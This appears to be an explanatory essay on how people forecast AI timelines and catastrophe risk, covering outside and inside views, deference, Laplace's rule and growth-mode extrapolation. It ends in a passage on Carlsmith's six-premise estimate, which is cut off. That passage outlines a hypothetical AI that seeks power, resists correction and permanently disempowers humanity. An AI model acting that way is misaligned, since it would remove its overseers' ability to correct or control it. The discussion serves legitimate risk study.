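# Inside-View and Outside-View Reasoning about AI Risk, and the Double Counting of Expert Opinion

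## What inside view, outside view and deference mean

Forecasts about AI risk deal with events that have not happened before. Forecasters give their *timelines*, a probability distribution over when AI of some stated capability will arrive, and many also give a *P(doom)*, the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. To reach these numbers, they may look at how often similar things happened in the past (usually called the "outside view"), work through the steps by which the event would come about (the "inside view"), or adopt the opinion of someone who seems to know better ("deference"). People use "outside view" and "inside view" so loosely that one forecast can be given both labels.

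The labels matter because people say "I think" both about what they have worked out themselves and about what they have picked up from others. For example, ten people might each say they think AI able to do most human jobs will probably arrive by 2035. Nine of them believe it because they heard it from the tenth, who worked it out from a chart of computing costs. Someone who hears all ten may well conclude that the date has strong support, having counted one piece of evidence ten times. Forecasters need words that keep the two kinds of belief apart, and the words they mostly use come from the study of projects that finish late.

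### The curriculum project

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes two ways of predicting how a project will go, a distinction the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had developed with his colleague Amos Tversky. Someone who takes the *inside view* looks at the project's plan, its people, and the obstacles they can foresee. Someone who takes the *outside view* disregards nearly all of those details and looks at "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects". Later writers call those cases a *reference class* and the procedure *reference class forecasting*.

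Kahneman's illustration came from his own experience. In 1976 he was on a team in Israel writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision-making under uncertainty. About a year in, he asked each member to estimate how many months the team still needed to get a complete draft to the Ministry of Education. The estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked one member, an expert in curriculum development, how long other teams that had started a curriculum from nothing had needed from the same stage. With some discomfort, the expert answered that about 40% of those teams had never finished. Of the rest, he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. He could name no advantage that their own team had over the others, and he thought its resources were slightly below average. On these figures the team had roughly an even chance of failing, and seven to ten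 years of work ahead if it succeeded. Nobody challenged the figures or acted on them. The team finished about eight years later, more than three times the longest estimate.

The expert had also written an estimate on a slip, and it was absurd given what he knew about how the other teams had fared. Kahneman and Lovallo attributed this to a general tendency to treat the current problem as unique and neglect relevant past cases. (They blamed the same tendency for excessive caution, since a person who considers each gamble alone misses how risks even out over many.) The expert thus gave the team both an opinion, which was off by a factor of three or more, and a memory of past cases, which pointed to about the right answer.

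The story is weak evidence, because it concerns one project and the reference class came from one man's memory. But it makes the terms clear, as does a smaller example in *inside outside view*, an entry in the glossary of LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. A worker who can do a fifth of a project each day expects, on the inside view, to finish in five days. But every earlier project was finished just before its deadline, and this one is due in thirty days, so on the outside view the worker expects to finish in thirty.

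In both examples, there are many past cases and they are closely alike. Human-level AI has never arrived before, so an outside view of its arrival has to rely on less similar comparisons, such as earlier technologies or the growth of the world economy. People began to use the term more broadly around when they applied it to cases like this.

### How the terms widened

*Inside vs. outside view*, a glossary entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives the 1993 meaning and two others. In one, a person's inside view is what they conclude by their own reasoning alone, and the outside view also takes into account that other reasoners have concluded something else. In the other, the contrast is between a first-person and a third-person perspective. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander used the words this way when he asked whether to explain depressed patients'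 behaviour by their brain chemistry or by the reasons the patients themselves would give.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, compiled the fullest catalogue of such uses. After reading the research behind *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock's book about people who did unusually well in forecasting tournaments, he urged his readers to use the outside view far more than came naturally. Two years later, in *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) asked them to stop using the phrase. He had spent the time in between listening to how people talked, himself included, and he drew up two lists of the uses he heard.

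He had heard people use "outside view" for reference class forecasting and for extending trends, such as predicting a date for AI from the growth of world output. They also used it for averaging several methods by feel, adjusting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias, deferring to expert surveys, markets or conventional wisdom, and starting from a low probability based on intuition. Some used it for the sense that AI catastrophe sounds too much like science fiction to be true, which he called the anti-weirdness heuristic. People used "inside view" for detailed models of how AI systems learn, but also for any model at all, expertise in a neighbouring field such as neuroscience, vividly imagining what a far larger system could do, and extending a trend when the forecaster had an argument for choosing it. They also used it for deferring to a few trusted people instead of a crowd.

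A timelines model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra appeared on both lists. It estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system powerful enough to transform the world, and when someone could afford that much. The model looks like an inside view compared with a simple extrapolation of economic growth, because it includes an account of what drives AI progress. But Kokotajlo thought it could be seen as an outside view when the alternative is simply believing what Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects.

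Kokotajlo had three complaints about this. First, when someone told him that an event seemed unlikely "on the outside view", he could not tell whether they were relying on a dataset or a feeling of strangeness, and when he asked, he had heard both answers. Second, people had come to believe that forecasters should take some outside views, add an inside view only if they are experts, and then weight them all by intuition. They credited this method to Tetlock, but as Kokotajlo read him, Tetlock tells forecasters to break the question into parts, find base rates for the parts, adjust with care, look for other perspectives and repeat, and reserves no step for experts. Third, and this bothered him most, experiments had shown that reference classes can correct certain biases, and people were citing that evidence to support habits no experiment had examined. For example, someone who suspects that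 her friends are too excited about AI might add ten years to her estimate. She has chosen the ten years by intuition and left out any bias that pushes the other way.

Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class, based on what he called fuzzy memory of hundreds of conversations with dozens of people. Several readers replied that they had rarely encountered the problem. Nobody has measured how common the confusion was, but the lists show that people use the term in different ways.

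His remedy was for people to name the method they were using. They would say "reference class forecasting" or "trend extrapolation" when they meant those, "analogy" when there were few cases or the resemblance was weak, "deference" when they were relying on someone else, and "wild guess" when they were only guessing. He didn't object to any of the methods, and thought even the anti-weirdness heuristic had its place.

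### Patterns and mechanisms

Some readers thought the remedy was too strong. Alex Altair, reviewing Kokotajlo's post on LessWrong, objected that people also misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism", yet these words still refer to something real. He had found the contrast between inside and outside views extremely useful in his own thinking. On LessWrong, tabooing a word means setting it aside temporarily to recall what one wanted it for, and Altair saw no case for a permanent ban. He preferred to advise people to pause before using the phrase and consider whether a more specific one would do. Kokotajlo called that version very sensible but kept his own, because the choice depended on how the advice worked in conversation, and reports on that conflicted.

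A second LessWrong reviewer suggested that the useful contrast might be that practices on the outside list focus on patterns and the general shape of things, while those on the inside list focus on mechanisms and depend on specific claims about how something works. The reviewer thought a person can keep this distinction without supposing that outside views have science behind them or that each question has a single correct outside view. In *Noise*, a later book with two co-authors, Kahneman made a similar shift, sometimes writing of "statistical" and "causal" thinking instead of outside and inside views. Another reader suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", which at least makes it clear that somebody chose the reference class.

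Cotra's model is less puzzling if "inside view" and "outside view" are relative terms, as one commenter proposed. In a discussion of how a computer chip works, someone takes the outside view by pointing to the decades-long growth in chip performance. In a discussion that starts from long-run growth curves, someone takes it by asking how often predictions of a historic turning point have been right. Each speaker steps back from the level of detail at which the discussion began. This fits how people speak, but it also means that "outside view" doesn't identify a method unless the reader knows what came before it in the conversation.

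Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and was among the first to write at length on AI risk, doubted that new words would help. He predicted that people would go on picking the cases that gave the answer they wanted, and would now call it reference class forecasting. By his test, a forecaster is drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another. He pointed out that the experiments supporting the outside view had people predict another case of the same kind, such as how late this year's Christmas presents will be, given how late they were in earlier years. A reader replied that even this requires judging that this year resembles the last ten, so the difference is one of degree. That seems right, but the difference is large. The curriculum team had a reference class by Yudkowsky's test, since its own expert could find nothing that set it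 apart, but most of the comparisons that people draw for human-level AI would fail the test.

### Three operations

Later sections use "outside view" in the 1993 sense and otherwise describe what a forecaster does. *Forecasting from past cases* means choosing a reference class, finding how often the outcome occurred in it, and applying that frequency to the new case. This includes extending a trend, where the earlier years of the series are the cases. *Forecasting from a causal model* means listing the steps that would lead to an outcome, estimating a probability or quantity for each, and combining them. *Deferring* means changing one's belief because of what someone else believes, apart from the reasons they give.

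These three definitions cover most of Kokotajlo's items. Believing an expert survey and believing two trusted friends are both deference, though he had heard the first called outside view and the second inside view. Cotra's model is a causal model that takes some of its quantities from past trends, so it combines two of the three. The anti-weirdness heuristic is a forecast from past cases that nobody has counted. An intuitive correction for bias fits none of the definitions, and a forecaster who makes one should say so.

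Deference is worth separating from forecasting based on past cases because the difference matters when opinions are added up. Two people who defer may have deferred to the same person, in which case their agreement adds nothing to what that person said, while two people who forecast from past cases may have used different cases. One reader of Kokotajlo argued against the separate category. He said that deferring to experts means reasoning that experts are usually right about their field, which is itself a forecast from past cases, with expert opinions as the cases. This is a good account of why deference can be rational, but it does not address how to add up opinions.

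How a forecaster reasons is separate from whether the conclusion is her own. An economist who derives a date for AI from how fast past technologies spread has taken an outside view, and she reached the conclusion herself. If her student adopts a date that a colleague derived from an elaborate causal model, his belief rests on an inside view, although he has done no modelling himself. Using "inside view" to mean "what I think before listening to others" misdescribes both cases.

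### Independent impressions and all-things-considered views

What a person thinks before deferring to others needs its own name, and people who argued about disagreement had been looking for one for years. On *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson ran and from which LessWrong later grew, Rolf Nelson, Hal Finney and Yudkowsky discussed how to distinguish a person's own impression from the belief they hold after taking account of what others think. The two can differ a good deal. For example, a chess player might see a win for White but bet on a draw because a grandmaster has called the position a draw, and she could honestly give either result as her opinion.

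*Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, a 2009 LessWrong post by Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk, advises people to tell listeners how strong their own evidence is, rather than the conclusion they reached after combining it with everything else. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), which argues for giving one's own opinion no more weight than a peer's, draws the distinction again, between a person's credence "by my lights" and their credence "all things considered". The pair of terms now in use comes from Michael Aird's *Independent impressions* (2021), which also proposed norms for when to report each.

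An *independent impression*, in Aird's sense, is what a person would believe if they gave no weight to the fact that others believe something. The reasons others give still count. If a colleague explains why a certain bottleneck will slow AI down, and the explanation holds up, it belongs in one's independent impression, but the fact that a clever and careful colleague is convinced by it does not. An *all-things-considered view* is what a person believes after also taking the opinions of others into account. A few months earlier, Kokotajlo had included "independent impression" among his replacements for "inside view". His example was a speaker whose own impression is that human-level AI is very far off, and who adds that many people he respects disagree.

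Hanson worried about where to draw the line between deference and thinking for oneself. Suppose a forecaster looks up how much computation went into training a certain system. She believes the figure because somebody published it, which sounds like deference, yet nobody would ordinarily say she had given up her own judgment. If looking things up counts as deference, almost nothing remains of anyone's independent impression, since no one has personally counted the world's computer chips. But if it counts as one's own thinking, a person could adopt the median date from a survey of experts and call it an impression.

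A workable way to distinguish using an input from deferring is to ask what the borrowed item is about. A figure for computation is an input to the question of when AI will arrive, whereas a survey median is other people's answer to that question, so adopting it is deference. Many items fall in between. An estimate of how much computation the human brain performs is an input, but it is also an expert judgment that other experts dispute, and a forecaster who adopts it has taken on a good part of a conclusion. Deference is therefore a matter of degree, which makes some items hard to classify, but a forecaster can always name the item and its source.

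The word "independent" in the term can also mislead. It means that the impression does not rest on other people's verdicts, but two such impressions may still be statistically dependent. Two forecasters who never discuss their conclusions may have accepted the same estimate from the same report, and if the estimate is wrong, both will be wrong in the same direction.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

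Some arithmetic makes these distinctions exact. The *odds* of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing beliefs in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

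odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability to the claim that AI will do most human jobs by 2035. A new system then passes a difficult test. She judges that a pass at this date was 60% likely if the claim is true and 20% likely if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 3. This triples her odds from 1:9 to 3:9, which raises her probability to 3/(3+9), or 25%. The probability grows by a smaller factor than the odds, and the difference is larger when the starting probability is higher. If she had started at 50%, the same evidence would have raised her odds from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. Evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false has a ratio of 1 and leaves her probability unchanged.

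The 25% is her independent impression. She then learns that a well-informed colleague thinks the claim is true, though he does not say why. She judges that he would be twice as likely to think so if it were true as if it were false. This doubles her odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%, which is her all-things-considered view.

The ratio of 2 has to account for what she already knows. If her colleague formed his opinion from the same test result and nothing else, and she has read that result correctly, then she learns nothing new from his belief, and its ratio is 1. The same holds for the ten people who named 2035. A listener who has heard the tenth, and knows that the other nine were only repeating him, should give each of those nine opinions a ratio of 1.

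## Forecasting AI from past cases and trends

A person forecasting from past cases starts with what happened in the reference class, then adjusts slightly for what is special about the present case. The curriculum team would have started with the record of earlier teams and needed a very good reason to promise a draft in less than seven years.

### Where the method has worked

Much of the evidence for the method comes from people planning their own work. In an experiment that Yudkowsky recounts in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, researchers asked some people to describe exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. These people expected, on average, to finish more than a week before Christmas, while others who only had to give a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so planning in detail had made the forecasts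 worse. Yudkowsky also describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked, they said they had also finished similar work one day before the deadline in the past, so, like the curriculum expert, they knew the right answer but had not used it.

Large construction projects also tend to cost more than planners expect. In 2002, Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues published a comparison of the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten had cost more than the estimate. Rail projects overran by about 45% on average, bridges and tunnels by 34%, and roads by 20%. In 2004, with Flyvbjerg's help, British transport officials used figures like these to create a rule for adjusting estimates without predicting what will go wrong on each project. A planner who wants an even chance of staying within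 budget adds 40% to the estimate for a rail line, and one who wants a four-in-five chance adds 57%.

These studies had many closely similar cases, and people mostly erred in the same direction because they are usually too optimistic about their own projects. Forecasts of AI lack both advantages. People forecasting when others will build human-level AI may be too credulous or too sceptical, and correcting for credulity makes the forecast worse if they were already too sceptical.

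### A class with no successes

In 2010 the LessWrong user taw used the outside view to dismiss the "singularity", the idea that AI systems will improve themselves and quickly transform the world. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* reports that taw put this idea in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", which he said had a 0% success rate. He offered two other classes with dismal records: beliefs in nearly omnipotent beings, and predictions that depend on technology nobody is close to having. He invited readers to find a class that made superhuman AI look likely, but doubted that they would.

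One commenter pointed out that the industrial revolution did bring a new world, and that some of the people who made fortunes from it had seen it coming. Another proposed using the reference class of shocking things that people had said science would never do, such as building flying machines and transmuting elements. Yudkowsky suggested classing taw's scepticism with beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which he said had never been right either. Taw had conceded a couple of months earlier, in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, that people can dispute which class is the proper one.

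taw's reference class is flawed because it groups predictions by how they sound. A prophecy of the Last Judgement and a forecast about computers both promise a new world, but whether the forecast comes true depends on whether engineers can build what it describes. Even accepting the class would not justify the figure of 0%, because a run of failures can show that success is rare but not that it is impossible.

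### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century what a run of failures does show. Suppose that every year has the same unknown chance *p* of success, and that before any evidence comes in, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* failed years, each value of *p* keeps a weight proportional to (1−*p*)ⁿ, so high values have nearly dropped out. Averaging the chance of *k* more failures, (1−*p*)ᵏ, over these weights gives (*n*+1)/(*n*+*k*+1). The chance of at least one success in the next *k* years is the remainder:

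*k* / (*n* + *k* + 1)

Historians usually date the start of AI research to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Seventy years have passed since then without human-level AI, so under Laplace's rule of succession the chance of it arriving in the next ten is 10/81, or about 12%. If taw's class held a hundred failed prophecies, the next one would have a 1/102 chance of coming true, or about 1%. That is low, but it still matters for an event that could end or remake human life.

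Counting in months instead of years barely changes the result, giving 120/961, still about 12%. The starting assumption has a much larger effect. A forecaster who applied the rule in 1956, with no failures on record, would have put the chance of human-level AI within ten years at 10/11, or 91%. That figure comes entirely from the assumption that a 90% yearly chance of success is no less plausible than a 1% chance.

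Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fixed this. It forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines in *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* as programs able to perform virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. His framework treats the search for AGI as a series of trials that each succeed or fail, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains, and it lets the forecaster choose a more sensible chance for the first trial. If that chance is 1/*m*, the rule becomes *k*/(*n*+*k*+*m*−1), and Laplace's version is the case where *m* is 2. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, the chance of AGI in the next ten years falls from 12% to 10/179, or 5.6%. With 1 in 300, it is 10/379, or 2.6%. In that last case, seventy years of failure have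 only lowered the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, so the forecast depends mostly on the forecaster's initial guess.

Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 is about 8%, though other reasonable choices give estimates from 1% to 18%. His *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021), a shorter account of the same work, gives 20% by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%. He also counted trials in years of researchers' work and in computation instead of calendar years, and found that faster growth in either raises the chance of early AGI.

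An example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose, in round figures, that the computation used to build the largest AI systems doubled every 20 months from 1956 to 2010 and every six months since then. That makes about 64 doublings. If each doubling counts as one trial and the recent pace continues, there will be 20 more trials in the next ten years, and Laplace's rule gives a 20/85, or 24%, chance of AGI in that time. If growth slows to one doubling every two years, there will be only five more trials, and the chance drops to 5/70, or 7%. But if each equal *amount* of computation counts as a trial, continued growth would mean about a million times more trials in the next decade than in all the years before, and the rule would make AGI practically certain. The forecast therefore depends on an assumption about how quickly extra computation brings diminishing returns, which the record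 of failures doesn't settle.

The first-trial chance in a semi-informative prior is a way of stating how hard the problem looked at the outset. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* thought the approach worthless, because "first trial" has no clear meaning in a research field and so can have no sensible probability. That goes too far, because we can check the first-trial chance against other problems. A comment on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* suggests that the same prior should also work for mind reading, a cure for ageing and fully immersive virtual reality. If someone lists thirty such ambitions that have each failed for seventy years, Laplace's rule implies that three or four of them will succeed in the next ten years. Anyone who finds this too many should also lower the first-trial chance for AGI, or explain what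 makes AGI different.

More seriously, the rule uses only one fact about AI research, which is that it has not succeeded yet. A field that had made no progress since 1956 would get the same 12% as one whose programs now write software and prove theorems. The formula leaves out measures of progress, such as the evaluation group METR's record of how long a task AI systems can complete. Someone who knows about these measures should treat the 12% as a starting point.

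### The base rate of extinction

P(doom) needs a different reference class, and humanity's survival record can look reassuring. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years to limit how high the risk of extinction from natural causes could be. They concluded that this risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year and probably below 1 in 87,000. At the higher rate, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million. At the lower rate, it would have been about 10%.

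But asteroids and volcanoes threatened people throughout those 200,000 years, and advanced AI did not. The record of technologies that could kill everyone goes back only to about 1945, so it is too short to be of much use. Given 81 years without extinction, Laplace's rule puts the chance of extinction in the next hundred at 100/182, or 55%, but that number comes almost entirely from the rule's starting assumption. People who look back will also always find that their species survived, because extinction would leave nobody to look. A forecaster could instead use the class of human species that met a more capable one, which includes the Neanderthals and gives a much grimmer answer.

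### Growth modes

Hanson's class consists of the times when growth itself sped up. In Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he later revised, he took estimates of world economic output going back two million years, 54 data points in all, and fitted them with a few periods of steady exponential growth. Before these he placed the growth of animal brains, which is not economic output but which he thought was the process that mattered at the time. His preferred model gives these figures:

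| What was growing | When the mode took over | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting economy | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming economy | 4856 BC | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industrial economy | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

If the next mode speeds growth up by one of the three factors in the last column, the doubling time falls from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate, and thought the change could come within a century. The December 2000 version was more careful. In its abstract, Hanson (2000), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change.

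The precision of Hanson's forecast depends on which curve he fitted. A simpler model, which adds four exponentials together, fits the data almost as well as his preferred one, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. In the simpler model, the current doubling time is 15 years, and the next one could be anywhere from under three weeks to four years. The date of the next change is even less certain. The simpler model puts it in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, depending on which earlier mode the industrial one resembles, and two sample dates from the preferred model, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when Hanson published them. His popular article in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, starts from a doubling time of 15 years, applies speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, and forecasts doubling in "a week to a month", but those figures give three weeks to three months.

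Other people have drawn different curves through much the same history. *Hyperbolic growth*, a short essay, lists how many years each successive doubling of output took: 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The sequence looks more like steady acceleration than a few jumps between stable rates. But the list continues with 20 years and more than 20, which fits neither steady acceleration nor Hanson's preferred model, where growth should have been speeding up towards the 6.3-year rate. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open whether a forecaster should extend the long acceleration or the recent stagnation. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built his own growth model, warned that any curve will fit if people explain every gap between curve and data as random error. He added that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may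 add little to argument in words.

Two or three events may also be too few to form a reference class. Holtz objects in his LessWrong comments (*All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*) that a related model relies on just two transitions in human history, and he suspects that people call them "phase shifts" to convince themselves that some simple law produced them. The forecaster Ege Erdil answered that nobody can assume the present growth rate will last forever either, so a forecast of future transitions needs some model of how often they have occurred. I think the two positions are compatible in practice, since two or three events can support a wide distribution but not an estimate as narrow as 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

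### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to be about as important and to take decades to have its full effect. Someone must first turn a new method into products, then people and firms must adopt them, and then the firms must reorganise their work, with delays at each step. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric power because their owners had to change the layout of the buildings and how people worked. A similar delay for AI would leave time to notice harms and respond.

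Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argued that people in careful professions such as medicine and law had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions, so adoption was already faster than one would expect from the precedents. They also expected that AI systems able to do research would speed up invention.

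The disagreement is about what caused the delays. Electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them. Past delays are a fairly good guide to AI adoption if people still have to do the reorganising, but a poor one if AI systems can do part of it themselves. The history of adoption also has little bearing on what happens inside an AI company, which can use a new system before anyone outside knows about it.

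Narayanan and Kapoor did not try to get a probability of extinction from history. They had argued in 2024 that extinction by AI has no reference class, and so no frequency to look up. Their later essay is consistent with that argument, because many technologies have spread through an economy but none has killed everyone.

### The quarrel over who picks the class

Hanson and Yudkowsky began arguing about this long before either of taw's posts. *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Yudkowsky, 2005), posted to the Extropy mailing list, maintained that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive, because the method needs cases that are close to repeated draws from one distribution and nobody has those for AI. Hanson had suggested looking at predictions of events that the predictor called unlike anything before, and counting how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson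 must have had a good idea of what he would find when he chose that class. He asked why Hanson had not chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. No existing source lists the members of Hanson's class, so whoever compiled them would tend to remember the successes or the failures, depending on what they hoped to show.

Hanson (2005), replying in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, correctly pointed out that Kahneman and Lovallo set no such strict condition and had warned against treating each decision as unique. He thought the inside view so often bad that a crude outside view is typically a big improvement, and compared this to how simple linear formulas often beat expert intuition. But researchers showed the strength of those formulas on repeated judgments with answers they could check, such as which students will get good grades, and Yudkowsky said this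 condition was missing.

Yudkowsky made the point more concretely in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* by comparing the available data. For homework, a forecaster has records of many students and assignments, including several by the student in question, so predicting the next one is like drawing another ball from a barrel after drawing many similar ones. For self-improving AI, the forecaster has Hanson's four growth rates. Yudkowsky accepted that these make an interesting argument, but he rejected telling people to stop there and distrust any argument about how AI works, since the only support for doing so was the experiments on homework and shopping. He also complained of "reference class tennis", in which taw and Hanson had reached different predictions by choosing different classes. To show how easy it is to choose a class, he proposed one of his own, great changes in how things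 come to be designed. It included AI, the origin of life and the origin of human design, and its lesson was that people who expect business as usual end up looking foolish. But he mostly preferred reasoning about causes to using analogies, even if that gave him only weak and vague predictions.

Hanson objected in the comments that he had spent far more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people had, and had never tried to end the conversation. He saw the two views as lying on a continuum, with outside views relying on surface features that people have long found useful, and inside views relying on more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. He asked Yudkowsky to examine the track record of others who had reasoned with concepts like "intelligence" and "self-improving". That request is fair, and Hanson's concept of "growth modes" should be examined in the same way.

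In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), Yudkowsky warned against extending a trend past a change in whatever produces it. Human engineers produced Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, and he was content to extend that curve from 2008 to 2015, when the same kind of engineers would still be doing the work. But if minds that run a million times faster took over the engineering, he argued, progress should speed up, though he would not say by how much or whether it would still be exponential. He called this kind of causal argument, which yields only a rough, qualitative prediction, a "weak inside view."

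A reader answered that computers already helped to design chips, and that each generation needed more of this help to keep the same pace because the problems were getting harder. The reader added that people who bet against the curve because of a theory had done badly. So a trend can continue after its causes change, if another change offsets the effect. Yudkowsky said he did not know how to take the disagreement further and could think of no historical case in which the two kinds of prediction had clearly conflicted.

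*You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, applies the argument to everyday plans. It urges people to discard the old success rates for start-ups and research careers because those rates come from a world without AI assistance. A young mathematician replied that AI tools had sped up his own work by a factor of 1.25 at best, and asked to hear from anyone who had achieved a factor of five.

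In *Multitudinous outside views*, David Manheim, a superforecaster (someone selected for accuracy in forecasting tournaments), explained why people choose different reference classes. He tried to forecast Tesla's share price, which had spent 90% of the past year between $200 and $1,000 but now stood at $1,800. That range was therefore useless, and the classes of all shares or all car makers seemed worse. To forecast the survival of North Korea's ruler, a demographer would look at men of his age, and a political scientist at dictators. Each expert's model of what drives the outcome determines which cases they count as similar. Manheim advised consulting several classes. In the comments, he added that combining a causal understanding with past cases should work better than searching for the perfect class. He had done very well at forecasting share prices by using the forecast implied by the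 options market, while others built their own models from past prices.

Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, illustrate it with a rodeo where only 10 of the 1,000 people attending paid to get in. Based on the whole crowd, the chance that Alfred, who attended, didn't pay is 99%. But he is a former boy scout, and nine of the ten scouts paid, which puts the chance at 10%. He is also Canadian, and two of the three Canadians paid, which puts it at 33%. He is the only Canadian scout, so no data exist for the narrowest class, and the data don't determine which of the broader classes to use.

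Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes many forecasts. If two models disagree about a large group of people, a researcher can check what happened to that group and correct whichever model was wrong. Nobody can do this for the forecast that matters most, because the first arrival of human-level AI will happen only once. But researchers could test the practice of choosing reference classes by collecting and scoring old long-range technology forecasts, as a reader of taw's post suggested in 2010.

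### Which objections are fatal

A forecast adds no evidence if the forecaster chose the reference class to fit the answer. If taw would have rejected any class that made the singularity likely, his 0% only restates his initial doubt, and Yudkowsky's class of two would have the same flaw if he had relied on it. A forecaster can guard against this by choosing the class before looking up the outcomes, or by reporting the result for every class that a reasonable opponent would propose.

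A change in what drives a trend also makes the trend useless for forecasting, but only once the change takes effect. Someone who expects AI systems to take over AI research in 2032 can still use present trends until then, but for later years needs a model of what those systems will do as researchers. Anyone who raises this objection also needs evidence that the change is coming. Without it, "this time is different" is the excuse Hanson warned about, and the students with the late essays could have given it too.

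Small classes, poor data and rival curves are less serious problems. They mean that the forecaster should give a wide range and revise the estimate readily when new evidence arrives. The same is true of the objection that AI is unlike anything before it, because a person who rejects every class still has to start from some probability. The versions of Laplace's rule worked out above, except the one that counts every unit of computation equally, give a probability of about 3% to 24% for human-level AI in the next ten years. That range rules out both taw's near-zero and near-certainty as starting points. To narrow it, a forecaster has to use what people know about how AI systems improve.

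## Forecasting AI from a model of how it will happen

Forecasters who want a narrower range than 3% to 24% can use a causal model in two main ways. Some list the events that would all have to happen, estimate the probability of each given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Others write equations for quantities that change over time, such as AI companies' computing power, and run them many times with different guesses for the uncertain values. If human-level AI arrives by 2035 in 300 out of 1,000 runs, the forecast is 30%.

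### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) uses a list to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently take control away from humanity by 2070. The estimate concerns systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would let them do. Because power helps with almost any goal, a system with a goal that its makers did not intend might seek power and resist anyone who tried to correct it.

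Carlsmith split this worry into six premises. The last column of the table shows how a group of superforecasters later judged the same premises.

| By 2070, assuming the premises above are true | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
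| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's first two premises together have a probability of 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%. The third brings this down to 20.8%, the fourth to 13.5%, the fifth to 5.4% and the last to 5.1%, which he rounded to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%.

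He gave reasons for each figure. For the third premise, he thought it would be very hard to build a system that never seeks power under any circumstances. He was much less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it meets, since companies will run tests and worry about liability. For the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, which is very far from the end of human control. But a world that had failed to prevent that much damage would also be less able to stop things getting worse.

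### Where the superforecasters disagreed

Good Judgment, a forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, recruited the superforecasters. They first answered alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform and revised their numbers. Carlsmith reported the final medians, from May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

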